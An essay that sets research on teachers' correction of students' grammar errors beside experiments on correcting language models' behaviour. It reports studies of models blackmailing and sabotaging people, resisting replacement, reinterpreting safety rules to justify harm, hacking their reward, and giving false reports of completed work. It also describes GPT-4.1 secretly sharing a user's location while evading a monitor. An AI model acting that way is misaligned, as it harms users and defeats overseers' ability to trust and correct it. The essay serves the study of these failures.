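On the original test, the advice worked as well as a matched set 28 times its size. On an automated assessment of a wider range of behaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the small and large matched sets. So two models with the same score on the original test had learned different amounts about how to behave in general.

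Anthropic had already seen something similar in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on matched dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with advice is better evidence.

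The results are at best suggestive about honesty. The three tests measure blackmail, sabotage and framing, which can involve deception, but they do not measure how often a model says something it does not believe. A model might learn from good advice to leave people's private lives alone and still falsely claim to have completed all ten checks in a task.

### The rewriting step

Producing the advice set took several steps, and Kutasov and colleagues removed some of them to see which mattered. A model started with a section of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. It used the section to write a user's request for advice, improved the request, and drafted an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

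The rate of misaligned acts was 2 per cent when the requests were not revised, which is within the margin of error of the rate for the full process. It was 19 per cent when the drafts were not given their final rewrite. Training on those drafts was barely better than no training, even though a model had written them under instructions to follow the constitution.

The final rewrite is also a correction, since it replaces a flawed answer with a better one. CH-Wang and colleagues gained nothing from fine-tuning on rewritten answers alone. But their small model repaired marked spans, whereas in Anthropic's experiment a stronger model, given a statement of principles, rewrote whole answers. CH-Wang and colleagues also measured human preference, while Anthropic measured misaligned acts. Still, the two results make it hard to generalize about training on rewrites without knowing what the rewriter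 put into them.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning. But the rewrite may also have helped by removing faults from the drafts, such as advice that was slightly too willing to go around the rules. In classroom terms, the 18-point difference might come from better explanations or from more accurate direct corrections, and leaving out the rewrite step removes both. The same problem would arise on a smaller scale with an annotator's span if the rewritten passage were both more honest and better argued.

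The experiments are also relevant to whether an annotator should replace the Hallam and Reyes reference with an admission of ignorance or with a real article. Kutasov and colleagues taught models about the constitution either through documents, such as blog posts and essays, or through chats with an assistant that gave the same information. Models that read documents remembered more and did better on a hallucination test. The researchers suspect that when an assistant confidently answers questions about things a model doesn't know, the model can learn that assistants make things up. If so, supplying a real article that the model has never encountered might correct one reference but make the model more likely to invent others.

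### The same examples, different values

The experiments with advice changed both the examples and the reasons, but Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, changed only the reasons. They first trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different sets of documents explaining an assistant's preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same chats, in which an assistant expresses those preferences.

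After training, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each pattern was stronger when the documents were followed by chats about cheese than when they were followed by general chats that left cheese out. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random starting points.

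This is the clearest demonstration that identical corrections can teach different lessons, because both models were trained on the same cheese chats. By analogy, what a model learns from corrected citations might depend on its earlier training. But this is a toy example, and a preference for cheap goods is easier to learn than resistance to pressure.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned acts. They trained models on documents explaining why an AI system should accept being replaced, which drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed the same principles. The rate of misaligned acts fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. When the models were instead fine-tuned on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent.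 With enough of these conversations, Qwen3-32B did as well without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

A correction that comes with an explanation can state a rule, a reason or both, and classroom experiments rarely separate the two. Li and colleagues separated them by writing three sets of guidelines around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both longer sets reduced misaligned acts.

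Giving reasons was particularly effective against what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with extra rules and 2 per cent with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. The versions with extra rules and with reasons were the same length, and the researchers matched the amount of training, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasons better than the Anthropic comparisons that changed whole answers.

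A model could follow the rule "Give a reference only when you can identify the source" and still present an invented result without a reference. The reason for the rule, that readers will rely on what they are told, also applies to the invented result.

### Reasons that did not spread

Reasons do not always have this effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 documents that showed fictional AI systems choosing the right action and explained why the systems avoided the alternative. A second model was trained on documents about systems that chose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

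On multiple-choice questions that closely matched the documents, the first model gave the best answers and the second the worst. In more realistic conversations, including some chosen from ChatGPT traffic because they tended to produce deception, the two models mostly scored about the same. In tests with agents, neither differed reliably from the model trained without such documents.

OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its model never practised the behaviour that the stories described. Li and colleagues also found that documents had much less effect without demonstrations. But a lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent using documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, followed only by general chat training. Their documents covered Claude and its principles as well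 as invented characters, which may make it easier for a model to apply the lesson to itself.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar problem, in which early versions of Gemini 3 Flash could list the traits they had read about in documents before they reliably showed them in conversation. Adding training chats in which the model gave advice improved its behaviour on tests quite unlike those chats, such as playing a therapist to a client with delusions. The DeepMind team also judged critique and rewriting to be the most important stage, although it did not remove each stage in turn as Anthropic had.

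Good examples taught the wrong rule when they were too similar. The team wrote sensible examples of the model asking for clarification when a request was unclear, but the model then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" Corrected citations could fail in the same way if every correction replaced the citation with an admission of ignorance. The guidelines that worked best for Google DeepMind also explained when something else should take priority over a trait.

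## Whether accepting a correction means it was learned

A student usually responds to a teacher's correction, perhaps by repeating the right form, changing the sentence, or saying "yes" and carrying on. Language researchers call this visible response "uptake". A teacher can observe it within seconds, while collecting evidence from new writing takes weeks. If uptake were a reliable sign of learning, it would be a quick test for students and perhaps also for models, which often accept a correction at once and apologise.

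### Responses in four French classes

In *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake*, Lyster and Ranta (1997) defined "uptake" as whatever a student says immediately after a teacher's feedback, provided that it reacts in some way to the teacher's attempt to draw attention to something the student said. The reaction doesn't have to be correct, so a hesitation, a repetition of the error or a simple "yes" all count. If the student or a classmate produces the right form, the uptake is also a repair. Other writers had previously used the term for what learners say they have learned from a lesson.

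Lyster and Ranta (1997) analysed 18.3 hours of lessons in four French immersion classes in the Montreal area, where primary-school children studied subjects such as science in French. Teachers responded to 62 per cent of the student turns that contained an error. Students reacted to 55 per cent of these responses, but only 27 per cent of the responses led to a student correcting the error.

| Feedback | What the teacher does | Times used | Repair | Other uptake | No uptake |
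|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | Rephrases the student's words without the error | 375 | 18% | 13% | 69% |
| Elicitation | Pauses for the student to finish, or asks for the right form | 94 | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| Clarification request | Says "Pardon?" | 73 | 27% | 60% | 12% |
| Metalinguistic feedback | Comments on the form, as in "Is it feminine?" | 58 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Explicit correction | Says that the form is wrong and gives the right one | 50 | 36% | 14% | 50% |
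| Repetition | Repeats the error, usually with a change of tone | 36 | 31% | 47% | 22% |

Recasts and explicit corrections are spoken forms of direct correction, and they produced the least uptake. But part of the difference comes from how conversations work. A teacher who stops mid-sentence and waits is asking for a reply, whereas a recast lets the lesson continue. One student said "L'eau érable?" and the teacher answered, "L'eau d'érable. C'est bien." After "C'est bien" ("that's good"), the student had no reason to say anything. When feedback got no uptake, the teacher was usually the one who had moved on.

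A repair is also hard to interpret. All 66 repairs after recasts repeated what the teacher had just said, which a student can do without knowing what was wrong. The four kinds of feedback that withheld the right form led to 100 repairs. These are better evidence of learning because the students had to find the form themselves, but they may already have known it. In an earlier study by Lyster, a student discussing formal letters referred to "the thing at the bottom". The teacher repeated the phrase, and the student replied, "La salutation finale." Lyster and Ranta point out that the student knew the precise term and only needed prompting.

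The class with the most experience of French had 70 per cent uptake, compared with 43 to 50 per cent in the others. Lyster and Ranta thought finding the right form might help students retrieve it more easily or revise a mistaken rule, but they did not test learning and wrote that claims about it "remain speculative".

### Uptake and later tests

Loewen (2005), in *Incidental Focus on Form and Second Language Learning*, ran such a test. He observed 17 hours of lessons in 12 classes at a private language school in Auckland and identified 491 episodes in which attention turned briefly from what people were saying to the language itself. He then wrote individual questions for the students involved in each episode. They recalled the point at least partly correctly nearly 60 per cent of the time a day later, and 50 per cent two weeks later. Successful uptake significantly predicted correct answers.

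This shows that uptake is some evidence of what a student will know later, but she may have known the form already rather than learned it in the episode. Researchers cannot easily test for this beforehand when errors arise spontaneously. In addition, the questions tested recall, and a student can remember a correction without using it when she writes.

An earlier experiment had found improvement with very little uptake. In *Conversational interaction and second language development*, Mackey and Philp (1998) compared two sets of English learners who took part in conversations, one of which also heard intensive recasts. Among the more advanced learners, those who heard recasts seemed to gain more in their use of difficult question forms, at least in the short term. Yet they usually didn't repeat the recasts and rarely changed what they had said. Mackey and Philp suggested that learners' responses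 may be "red herrings".

These results are compatible, because uptake can make a correct answer more likely without being necessary for learning. If learners can improve without responding, a student's silence does not show that a correction failed.

In *Responses to recast*, McDonough and Mackey (2006) had 58 Thai university students carry out conversational tasks with native speakers of English and take four tests over nine weeks. Recasts predicted progress to a more advanced stage of forming questions. So did producing the same type of question after a recast, but immediately repeating the recast did not.

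Suppose a student asks, "What he is doing?" and hears, "What is he doing?" If she repeats the correction, she may only be copying. If she then asks, "Where is she going?", she has applied the word order to new words, which is a small case of transfer. Even that new question may be a sign that she was ready to learn the form rather than a cause of her learning it, since a student about to master a form is more likely to produce it.

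In writing, learners usually show uptake by revising. Marking errors helped Truscott and Hsu's students revise more accurately, but they wrote no better afterwards. In 2010, Neomy Storch and Gillian Wigglesworth published a study of what students do between receiving feedback and revising. On day 5, pairs of students reviewed the feedback on a text and rewrote the text together while the researchers recorded their conversation. On day 28, each student wrote alone from the original prompt. The researchers looked for uptake in the joint revision and retention in the individual texts.

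Their close analysis of four pairs suggested that whether students took up and retained corrections depended on the type of error and, more importantly, on the students' attitudes, beliefs and goals. A student might accept a change to finish the task while still preferring her own wording. Four pairs are too few to show how common this is. The joint revision could also contain a correction that only one partner understood, and reusing the prompt made retention easier than a new subject would have.

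### Correction in a conversation

Suppose a user tells a model that Hallam and Reyes never published an article on naps. The model apologises and rewrites its answer without the reference, but its weights don't change.

When a user asks the question $x$ in a new conversation, the model gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. After the user's objection, the input also contains the model's first answer $a$ and the correction $c$, so the probability becomes

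$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, a, c)$$

The weights are the same in both expressions. The sentence "I cannot name a study that I am sure of" might have a probability of 0.02 before the objection and 0.90 after it. In the next conversation, it would return to 0.02. Some chatbots add saved notes to later conversations, but this too changes only the input. Training on the correction changes the weights, $\theta$, so it can affect answers to users who never objected.

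The comparison with students is weak here. A student who changes "visit" to "visited" may remember the correction next week, so her revision is slight evidence of learning. A model's revision is evidence only of what it could already do with the right input.

Sometimes a model accepts a correction only because it is sycophantic and gives way to any objection. A tester can check for this by objecting to accurate passages too and seeing whether the model withdraws a real reference as readily as a false one. In Lyster and Ranta's terms, a model that apologizes and then repeats the false reference or invents a different study shows uptake without repair, because it has responded to the correction without fixing the error.

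A model can always repair an invented citation by admitting that it has no source, even if it knows nothing about the topic. Successful repair is more informative in mathematics, where the model has to find the right answer.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how far a model's ability to correct an error depends on where the error appears. Tsui put the same wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and let the model continue. The measure of the difference, called the blind spot, is

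$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent. This is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own answer rather than in the user's message, not the share of errors it misses. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 28 per cent of the time when it was in its own answer would have a blind spot of 65 per cent.

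The accuracy figures show how large the gap was on each kind of problem. The last column gives accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's answer.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer | The same, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics with planted errors | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

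Adding one word reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. Tsui attributes their failure to ordinary fine-tuning data, in which answers rarely correct their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5 per cent figure does not apply to them.

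It also applies only to errors that somebody else inserted, many of which the model might never have made. Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. For factual errors, the kind most like the false reference, one model was right in 5.3 per cent of cases and another in 10.8 per cent.

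In Corder's terms, the inserted errors resemble mistakes, because the models could correct them once prompted to look again. Many of the natural ones may be what he calls errors, which the model can't correct because it lacks the right answer. But nobody told the models that the statements were wrong, so they may have accepted some that they could have corrected.

### Telling the model where to look

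In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, TokenHD, to estimate how likely each token in an answer is to be part of an error. They then took GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems and asked it to try again, up to three times. In one condition, they told the model only that its answer was wrong. In the others, they also marked the paragraphs or tokens that the detector suspected, or the true location of the errors.

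| Help given | Correct on the first try | Correct within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| No location | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| True location | 14.4% | 20.3% |

This resembles comparing two kinds of indirect correction, a cross in the margin and an underlined word. The more precise marks did better, but by only 0.8 percentage points after three tries. With two answers to each problem, there were at most 1,000 wrong answers to correct, so the gap is at most eight answers. Chance could easily produce that, and could plausibly explain the larger gap on the first try too.

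Even with the true location of the error marked and three attempts, GPT-4o-mini left about four in five of its wrong answers uncorrected. It is an old and fairly weak model, and a stronger one would do better on the same problems. But its results suggest that showing a model where its error is may not be enough for it to fix the error, just as underlining a mistake may not be enough for a student.

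### Training on an accepted correction

How a model responds when an error is pointed out can therefore help a developer decide how to correct it. If the model gives an accurate answer as soon as someone marks the faulty passage, and doesn't give way to false objections, it can already produce that answer, and training has to make it do so without the mark. If it fails even with the passage marked, it probably needs direct correction.

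Whether training on the revision changes unprompted answers depends partly on what the developer places before the revision. If the training example is the whole conversation, with a loss only on the revised answer, fine-tuning raises $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, a, c)$. The model learns to withdraw the reference after a user objects. Its first answers may also change, since they come from the same weights, but the loss does not require it. To train the first answer directly, the developer has to remove the objection and present the revision as a reply to the original question. CH-Wang and colleagues did something similar when they paired successive versions of an answer to one prompt.

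Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples of written reasoning that included corrections. This reduced the model's blind spot, its tendency to miss errors in its own answers that it would correct in a user's message, by 76 per cent. On school mathematics, the model recovered from 36 per cent of the errors inserted in its own answers, up from 2 per cent. Its accuracy when the error was in the user's message fell from 65 to 56 per cent, which accounts for a small part of the narrower gap between the two. Over 98 per cent of the training examples came from outside mathematics, so the habit of correcting itself had transferred to mathematics from other subjects.

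But every test item starts with an existing error, so the experiment did not measure whether the model made fewer errors to begin with. A model trained this way on citations could become very good at withdrawing invented studies while inventing as many as before.

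## Whether correcting one kind of grammar error improves others

Nearly all the classroom gains described so far are in types of error that a teacher corrected. The third step of transfer would be for students to also make fewer errors of types that the teacher didn't correct. This is the closest parallel in classroom research to the question of whether a model trained on corrected citations will also report its own work more truthfully.

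Frear uses a sentence with four errors to illustrate the two ways of marking a text: "I walk hame yesterday and eat a breakfasts." A teacher giving comprehensive feedback writes "walked", "home", "ate" and "breakfast" above the errors. A teacher giving focused feedback on the past tense writes only "walked" and "ate", and leaves the misspelling and the incorrect plural unmarked. If the student's plurals then improve more than those of students who received no corrections, the feedback has helped with a type of error it didn't correct. Frear's experiment in Taiwan could not detect this because he scored only the past tense.

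### Focused and comprehensive feedback compared

In 2008 Rod Ellis and colleagues compared two ways of correcting grammar with 49 students at a Japanese university, who wrote a series of narratives. One group had only their use of "a" and "the" corrected, a second had articles and other errors corrected, and a third had nothing corrected. All three groups improved at first. In the delayed test, both corrected groups used articles more accurately than the third, and neither did better than the other.

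In *Marking time*, a thesis on the same comparison, Hamlin (2013) points out that both groups received many article corrections, so their treatment may not have differed much. Ellis and colleagues also measured only articles. Their result suggests that correcting other errors as well does little harm to learning articles, but it cannot show whether correcting articles helps with anything else.

In 2009, Sheen, Wright and Moldawa studied four groups of intermediate learners of English. The focused group received corrections of articles, and the comprehensive group received corrections of articles and four other features. A third group did the same writing without corrections, and a fourth took only the first and last tests. Storch (2010) explains in *Critical Feedback on Written Corrective Feedback Research* that the two uncorrected groups allowed the researchers to separate the effect of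 correction from that of practice. According to Hamlin, the focused group improved significantly more than the comprehensive group and the control group. Four weeks later it was still ahead of the control group, while the comprehensive group was not. Sheen and her colleagues thought that correcting many kinds of error at once could overload a student's attention.

Later comparisons of focused and unfocused correction have been inconclusive. *The Efficacy of Focused and Unfocused Written Corrective Feedback* reports an experiment with 86 learners in which both approaches improved accuracy at first, but only the gains from focused feedback lasted. Hamlin found no difference in overall accuracy between two classes of 19 pupils at a girls' school in Brunei, and judged that both approaches had limited value there.

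Comprehensive feedback seems to work on average. *A Research Synthesis of Unfocused Feedback Studies in the L2 Writing Classroom* combines 34 comparison-group studies in which students wrote compositions. Short-term tests took place within about a week of the feedback, and long-term tests at least three weeks after it.

| Test | Studies | Average effect | 95% interval | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
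| Short term | 34 | 0.47 | 0.32 to 0.62 | −0.57 | 1.73 |
| Long term | 12 | 0.75 | 0.20 to 1.31 | −0.42 | 5.74 |

The larger long-term figure is weak evidence that the benefit grows with time. Only 12 of the studies had delayed tests, and one of those reported an effect of 5.74, which is implausibly large for a course of corrections. Leaving that study out would reduce the average from 0.75 to about 0.30, though this is a rough estimate because it weights the studies equally and the synthesis does not. The short-term figure is more trustworthy, and is not far from the 0.34 that Brown, Liu and Norouzian found for comprehensive correction.

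None of this is evidence that correcting some types of error improves others, however, because comprehensive feedback leaves almost no type uncorrected. Even with focused feedback, researchers can detect such improvement only if they also measure the forms the teacher ignored.

### Rules and idioms

Ferris thinks correction works best on errors covered by a rule, which she calls treatable. Untreatable errors are idiosyncratic, so the student has to learn each correct form separately. Her view is a reason to expect correcting one error to help with others in some cases but not in others. Storch lists verb tense, subject-verb agreement and articles among the treatable errors, and wrong word choices and missing words among the untreatable ones.

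The verb in "Last summer I visit my aunt" is a treatable error. A student who understands why the teacher wrote "visited" can then write "cooked" and "walked" without having been corrected on those verbs.

"We put down the fire" contains an untreatable error. A teacher can change "down" to "out", and the student may then know to say "put out" for a candle or a cigarette. But the correction doesn't help her work out that people turn off a computer and call off a meeting, because no general rule connects words like "out" and "off" with the meanings of the verbs.

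A 2005 study by Bitchener, Young and Cameron fits the distinction. They corrected students' errors in three forms over 12 weeks, and the students became more accurate in the simple past and the definite article but not in prepositions, which are much harder to reduce to rules. Truscott objected that the control group had fewer hours of English lessons than the others, so the gains might have come from the teaching. This is a serious objection to the claim that correction worked, but a weaker one to the contrast between the forms, since extra lessons could have helped with prepositions too.

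Correcting errors in forms that follow a rule does not always improve new writing, though. *Effects of written feedback and revision on learners' accuracy* (2014) reports an experiment in which Japanese university students received feedback on the indefinite article and on hypothetical conditionals, such as "If I had a car, I would drive." In new writing, their conditionals improved but their articles did not. Both forms largely follow rules, so the distinction between rules and idioms does not explain the difference. In the Dutch schools, corrections also reduced errors outside grammar, such as poor word choice, which Ferris would class as untreatable.

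Ferris's distinction mostly concerns whether correcting an error helps with other errors of the same type. The rule for the past tense does not cover articles, so a student could master it and go on writing "a breakfasts". A correction can help with a different type of error only if the two types have something in common. Subject-verb agreement and plural nouns plausibly do, because to correct either "My friends lives in Lyon" or "I have two friend", a student has to notice whether she means one friend or several.

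### Forms that nobody corrected

In *The Effects of Focused vs. Unfocused Written Teacher Correction*, Karimi and Fotovatnia studied three classes of Iranian undergraduates, 82 students in all. One class received corrections only for subject-verb agreement on two narratives. Another received corrections for agreement, plurals, articles, prepositions and the possessive "s", and the third received none. The researchers then scored all five forms separately.

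The class corrected only on agreement did better than the control class on plurals, and most of that advantage remained in the delayed test. This looks like what would happen if students had learned a rule that applies to both forms. But the class scored highest on articles, not on agreement. If the corrections taught students to pay attention to number, agreement should have improved first.

Karimi and Fotovatnia attributed the odd result for articles to uncontrolled differences between students. Such differences could also explain the result for plurals. The researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions, so any difference between the classes in ability or teaching could look like a lasting effect of the feedback. They also ran ten separate significance tests, one for each of five forms on two occasions. If feedback had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still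 be a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result.

Frear and Chiu (2015), in *The effect of focused and unfocused indirect written corrective feedback*, marked errors in the writing of college students in Taiwan without supplying the right forms. For one group they marked only errors in weak verbs, the regular verbs that form the past with "-ed", and for another they marked errors of all kinds. Both groups were more accurate than the control group in new texts, immediately and in a delayed test, on weak verbs and on all structures taken together.

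The second measure includes the weak verbs themselves, so its rise doesn't necessarily mean that marking them improved the rest of the students' English. If weak verbs make up a tenth of the structures in a text and students get 30 percentage points more of them right, total accuracy rises by three points even if nothing else changes. A separate score for everything except weak verbs would have been much more informative.

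Frear and Chiu doubted that the students had learned anything about weak verbs from a single round of marks. They suggested that the marks prompted the students to take more care over accuracy in general. This would explain why the two kinds of feedback had such similar effects, since a student can see from either one that her teacher is looking at her grammar. It would also allow improvement to spread to other grammar that shares no rule with weak verbs. However, taking care only helps with forms that a student already knows, so in Corder's terms it would reduce her mistakes but not her errors.

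Most experiments provide even less evidence than this. In *The effectiveness of providing second language (L2) writers with on-line written corrective feedback*, Bitchener, East and Cartner (2010) ran a pilot with 20 advanced students in New Zealand. They identified eight categories of error in the students' first texts and gave feedback on the two most common, noun number and subject-verb agreement. Over about six weeks, the combined error rate for those two fell from 15.6 to 6.3 per cent in the group that received direct corrections, and from 22.4 to 4.5 per cent in the group that received codes. The pilot had no control group. Tracking the other six categories, which included tense and articles, would have tested whether the improvement spread, but the researchers followed up only the two they had corrected.

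This limitation is typical of the field, and Bitchener's experiments on articles share it. Falhasiri counts only a handful of studies that compare focused with comprehensive feedback. Bonilla López, Van Steendam and colleagues (2021) note in *Comprehensive corrective feedback in foreign language writing* that many studies cover the effect of comprehensive feedback on overall accuracy, but few examine which kinds of error respond. The classroom evidence is therefore fairly good that correction improves the corrected forms. It may also improve other forms, but this is unproven, and too few researchers have looked to conclude that it doesn't.

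### Labelling how far a correction reaches

Teachers act as if some corrections generalise more than others. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that teachers gave the right form for 65 per cent of untreatable errors but only 37 per cent of treatable ones. For treatable errors they more often gave a hint, presumably because the student could work out the right form from a rule.

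Coyne and colleagues wanted software to make the same choice, so they had annotators label each error in a set of learners' sentences by whether it reflects a fairly predictable rule of English or something more idiosyncratic. The annotators also gave each error one of 81 tags describing the gap in the learner's knowledge. Existing tags such as "missing preposition" describe only the surface error. The missing preposition might belong to a phrasal verb in one sentence and to an ordinary phrase of place in another, and the student needs a different lesson in each case.

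Two of the paper's co-authors, both with teaching experience, labelled 456 examples in three batches and discussed their disagreements after each batch. They agreed on whether an error was generalisable 70 per cent of the time in the first batch and 80 per cent in the last. That is moderate agreement, since two people choosing labels at random would agree about half the time. Coyne and colleagues knew of no accepted list of generalisable errors, and the labels are teachers' predictions. The experiment then tested the quality of automatically written feedback, but did not measure whether learners who received it improved on other sentences.

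Their rule for marking spans is useful beyond language teaching. In "We put down the fire", only "down" has to change, but annotators following the guidelines highlight "put down", because the lesson concerns the two words together. An annotator correcting the nap answer must similarly choose whether to mark only "2016", the whole reference to Hallam and Reyes, or the reference and the claim it supports.

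### One rule or several in a model

Ferris's distinction suggests the hypothesis that correcting one type of failure in a model will reduce another to the extent that the model represents both as cases of one rule. The classroom results help make this hypothesis precise, but they cannot confirm it.

If the model had a settled false belief that Hallam and Reyes published an article on naps, correcting the reference would be like changing "put down" to "put out": it would fix one item and have little effect on other errors. If the model made up the reference because it had none, the same correction could be an example of the rule against presenting made-up information as fact, which also covers the false report on ten checks. An annotator could label corrections by how broadly they should generalize, as Coyne and colleagues do, but would first need to find out what the model believed.

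The annotator's categories may also differ from the model's. Falhasiri describes this problem in language teaching, where researchers have not agreed on what counts as one type of error. "Determiner" can be one type or several: articles, possessives such as "my", demonstratives such as "this", and quantifiers such as "many". Suppose a student who has had only articles corrected stops writing "I lost key" and starts writing "I lost my key". Her learning has spread to a second type of error if articles and possessives are counted separately, but not if all determiners are one type. Similarly, people may list invented citations and false progress reports as two types, but a model might learn them as one. It might also learn invented citations and invented quotations as two separate types.

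If improvement spreads to other errors because they share rules with the corrected one, correcting invented citations should help most with invented quotations and statistics. It should help less with a report that leaves out a failed test, because there the model has made nothing up. Applied to models, Frear and Chiu's explanation suggests instead that corrections make a model more careful in general, so all types of failure should improve by similar amounts.

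A researcher can look up which sentences a grammar rule covers and so predict where a correction should help. Nobody has a similar description of how a model groups dishonest acts, so the hypothesis is easy to fit to any result. In the experiments on invented code, for example, one could say that the model treated made-up methods, parameters and variables as cases of one rule and made-up imports as cases of another, but the only evidence for that grouping is the pattern of improvement it is supposed to explain. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure how the model represents the failure types before training it on any corrections, and then predict which types will improve.

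## Whether correcting one kind of dishonesty reduces other kinds

Transfer is easier to look for in a model than in a student, because researchers can train a model against one kind of lie, test it on another, and repeat the experiment with one component left out. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) gave an early sign that the effects of narrow training could spread. Anthropic, which published the work, reports that models learned to hack their own reward system by generalising from training in simpler settings. In that study, as in emergent misalignment, bad behaviour spread. More recent experiments have tried to make honesty spread.

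Few of these studies correct a false statement directly. Most train a model to tell the truth when asked afterwards whether it lied or has secret instructions. This is called self-report training. In the nap example, a developer would leave the Hallam and Reyes reference in place, ask whether the answer was truthful, and train the model to reply that it made the reference up. The model might then admit to many other kinds of dishonesty when asked, without its first answers becoming any more honest.

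### From school questions to secret objectives

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) has the widest gap between training and test. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 factual questions at high-school level. Each question appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on both of the model's replies in each conversation, so it learned to give wrong answers half the time as well as to admit them.

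For the test, the model carried out tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. Its system prompt contained a secret objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. An interrogator later asked the model to choose between stating that it had hidden goals and stating that it had none. Nothing in the training data involved secret objectives or orders to conceal them.

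The researchers scored the replies with the F1 measure, which penalises both missed secrets and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts admissions by models that had a secret objective, $FN$ counts their denials, and $FP$ counts false admissions by models that had none. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective and scored 0. After training, the average score was 0.98. The false admission rate was at most 1 per cent, so the model must have admitted to a real secret objective about 96 or 97 per cent of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when it had an innocent cover story.

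But the model pursued its secret objectives, and avoided detection by a monitor, about as often as before. It now answered honestly when questioned but still deceived the user during the task.

Training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it, from 72 per cent of the time to 61. The order to keep the secret was in the system prompt, so some admissions may have been disobedience. Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that this was the main cause, and an 11-point drop looks too small to explain a rise from no admissions to almost constant ones. They recommend future tests in which a model can be honest without disobeying anyone.

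### Marks's condition

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed that correcting a model's dishonesty works, and that the correction spreads to other kinds of dishonesty, only if the model would have been dishonest in the training setting. For example, if a model already says that elephants are larger than mice, training it to say so corrects no dishonesty and, on his account, will not make it more honest elsewhere.

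His main evidence is a variant of the experiment with school questions, in which the researchers kept the wrong answers in the conversations but trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions that followed. Marks reported, from correspondence with Li, that this version had almost no effect on later tests, because GPT-4.1 already admitted to the wrong answers and the training had nothing to change. The published results are a little less extreme. Detection of secret objectives fell sharply on only two of the four tasks, though the model revealed no details on any of them.

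In another variant, Li, Phuong and Tan trained the model only to give wrong answers half the time, without any admissions. Its accuracy in reporting whether its answers were true fell from 99 to 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This suggests that learning to answer falsely had made the model less honest about its answers, so training on admissions had some dishonesty to correct.

The loss function shows why this matters. Suppose the model chooses between an honest and a dishonest reply, gives the honest one a probability $p$, and has a loss of $-\log p$. If $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the score that favours honesty, then

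$$-\frac{\partial\,(-\log p)}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

The right-hand side is how strongly training pushes the score up. It is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.28 when $p$ is 0.72, so the second model gets a push 28 times as strong. This treats the two accuracy figures as probabilities, which is only roughly right. The calculation explains why training has little effect on honesty a model already has. It doesn't explain why a stronger push should affect honesty about secret objectives.

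Li, Phuong and Tan describe the condition slightly differently. They think the model has to admit to mistakes it would make itself. Part of the effect returned when they still trained on admissions alone but added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the wrong answers more like the model's own. This result fits both accounts, because a model that knowingly answers falsely may also become less willing to admit it.

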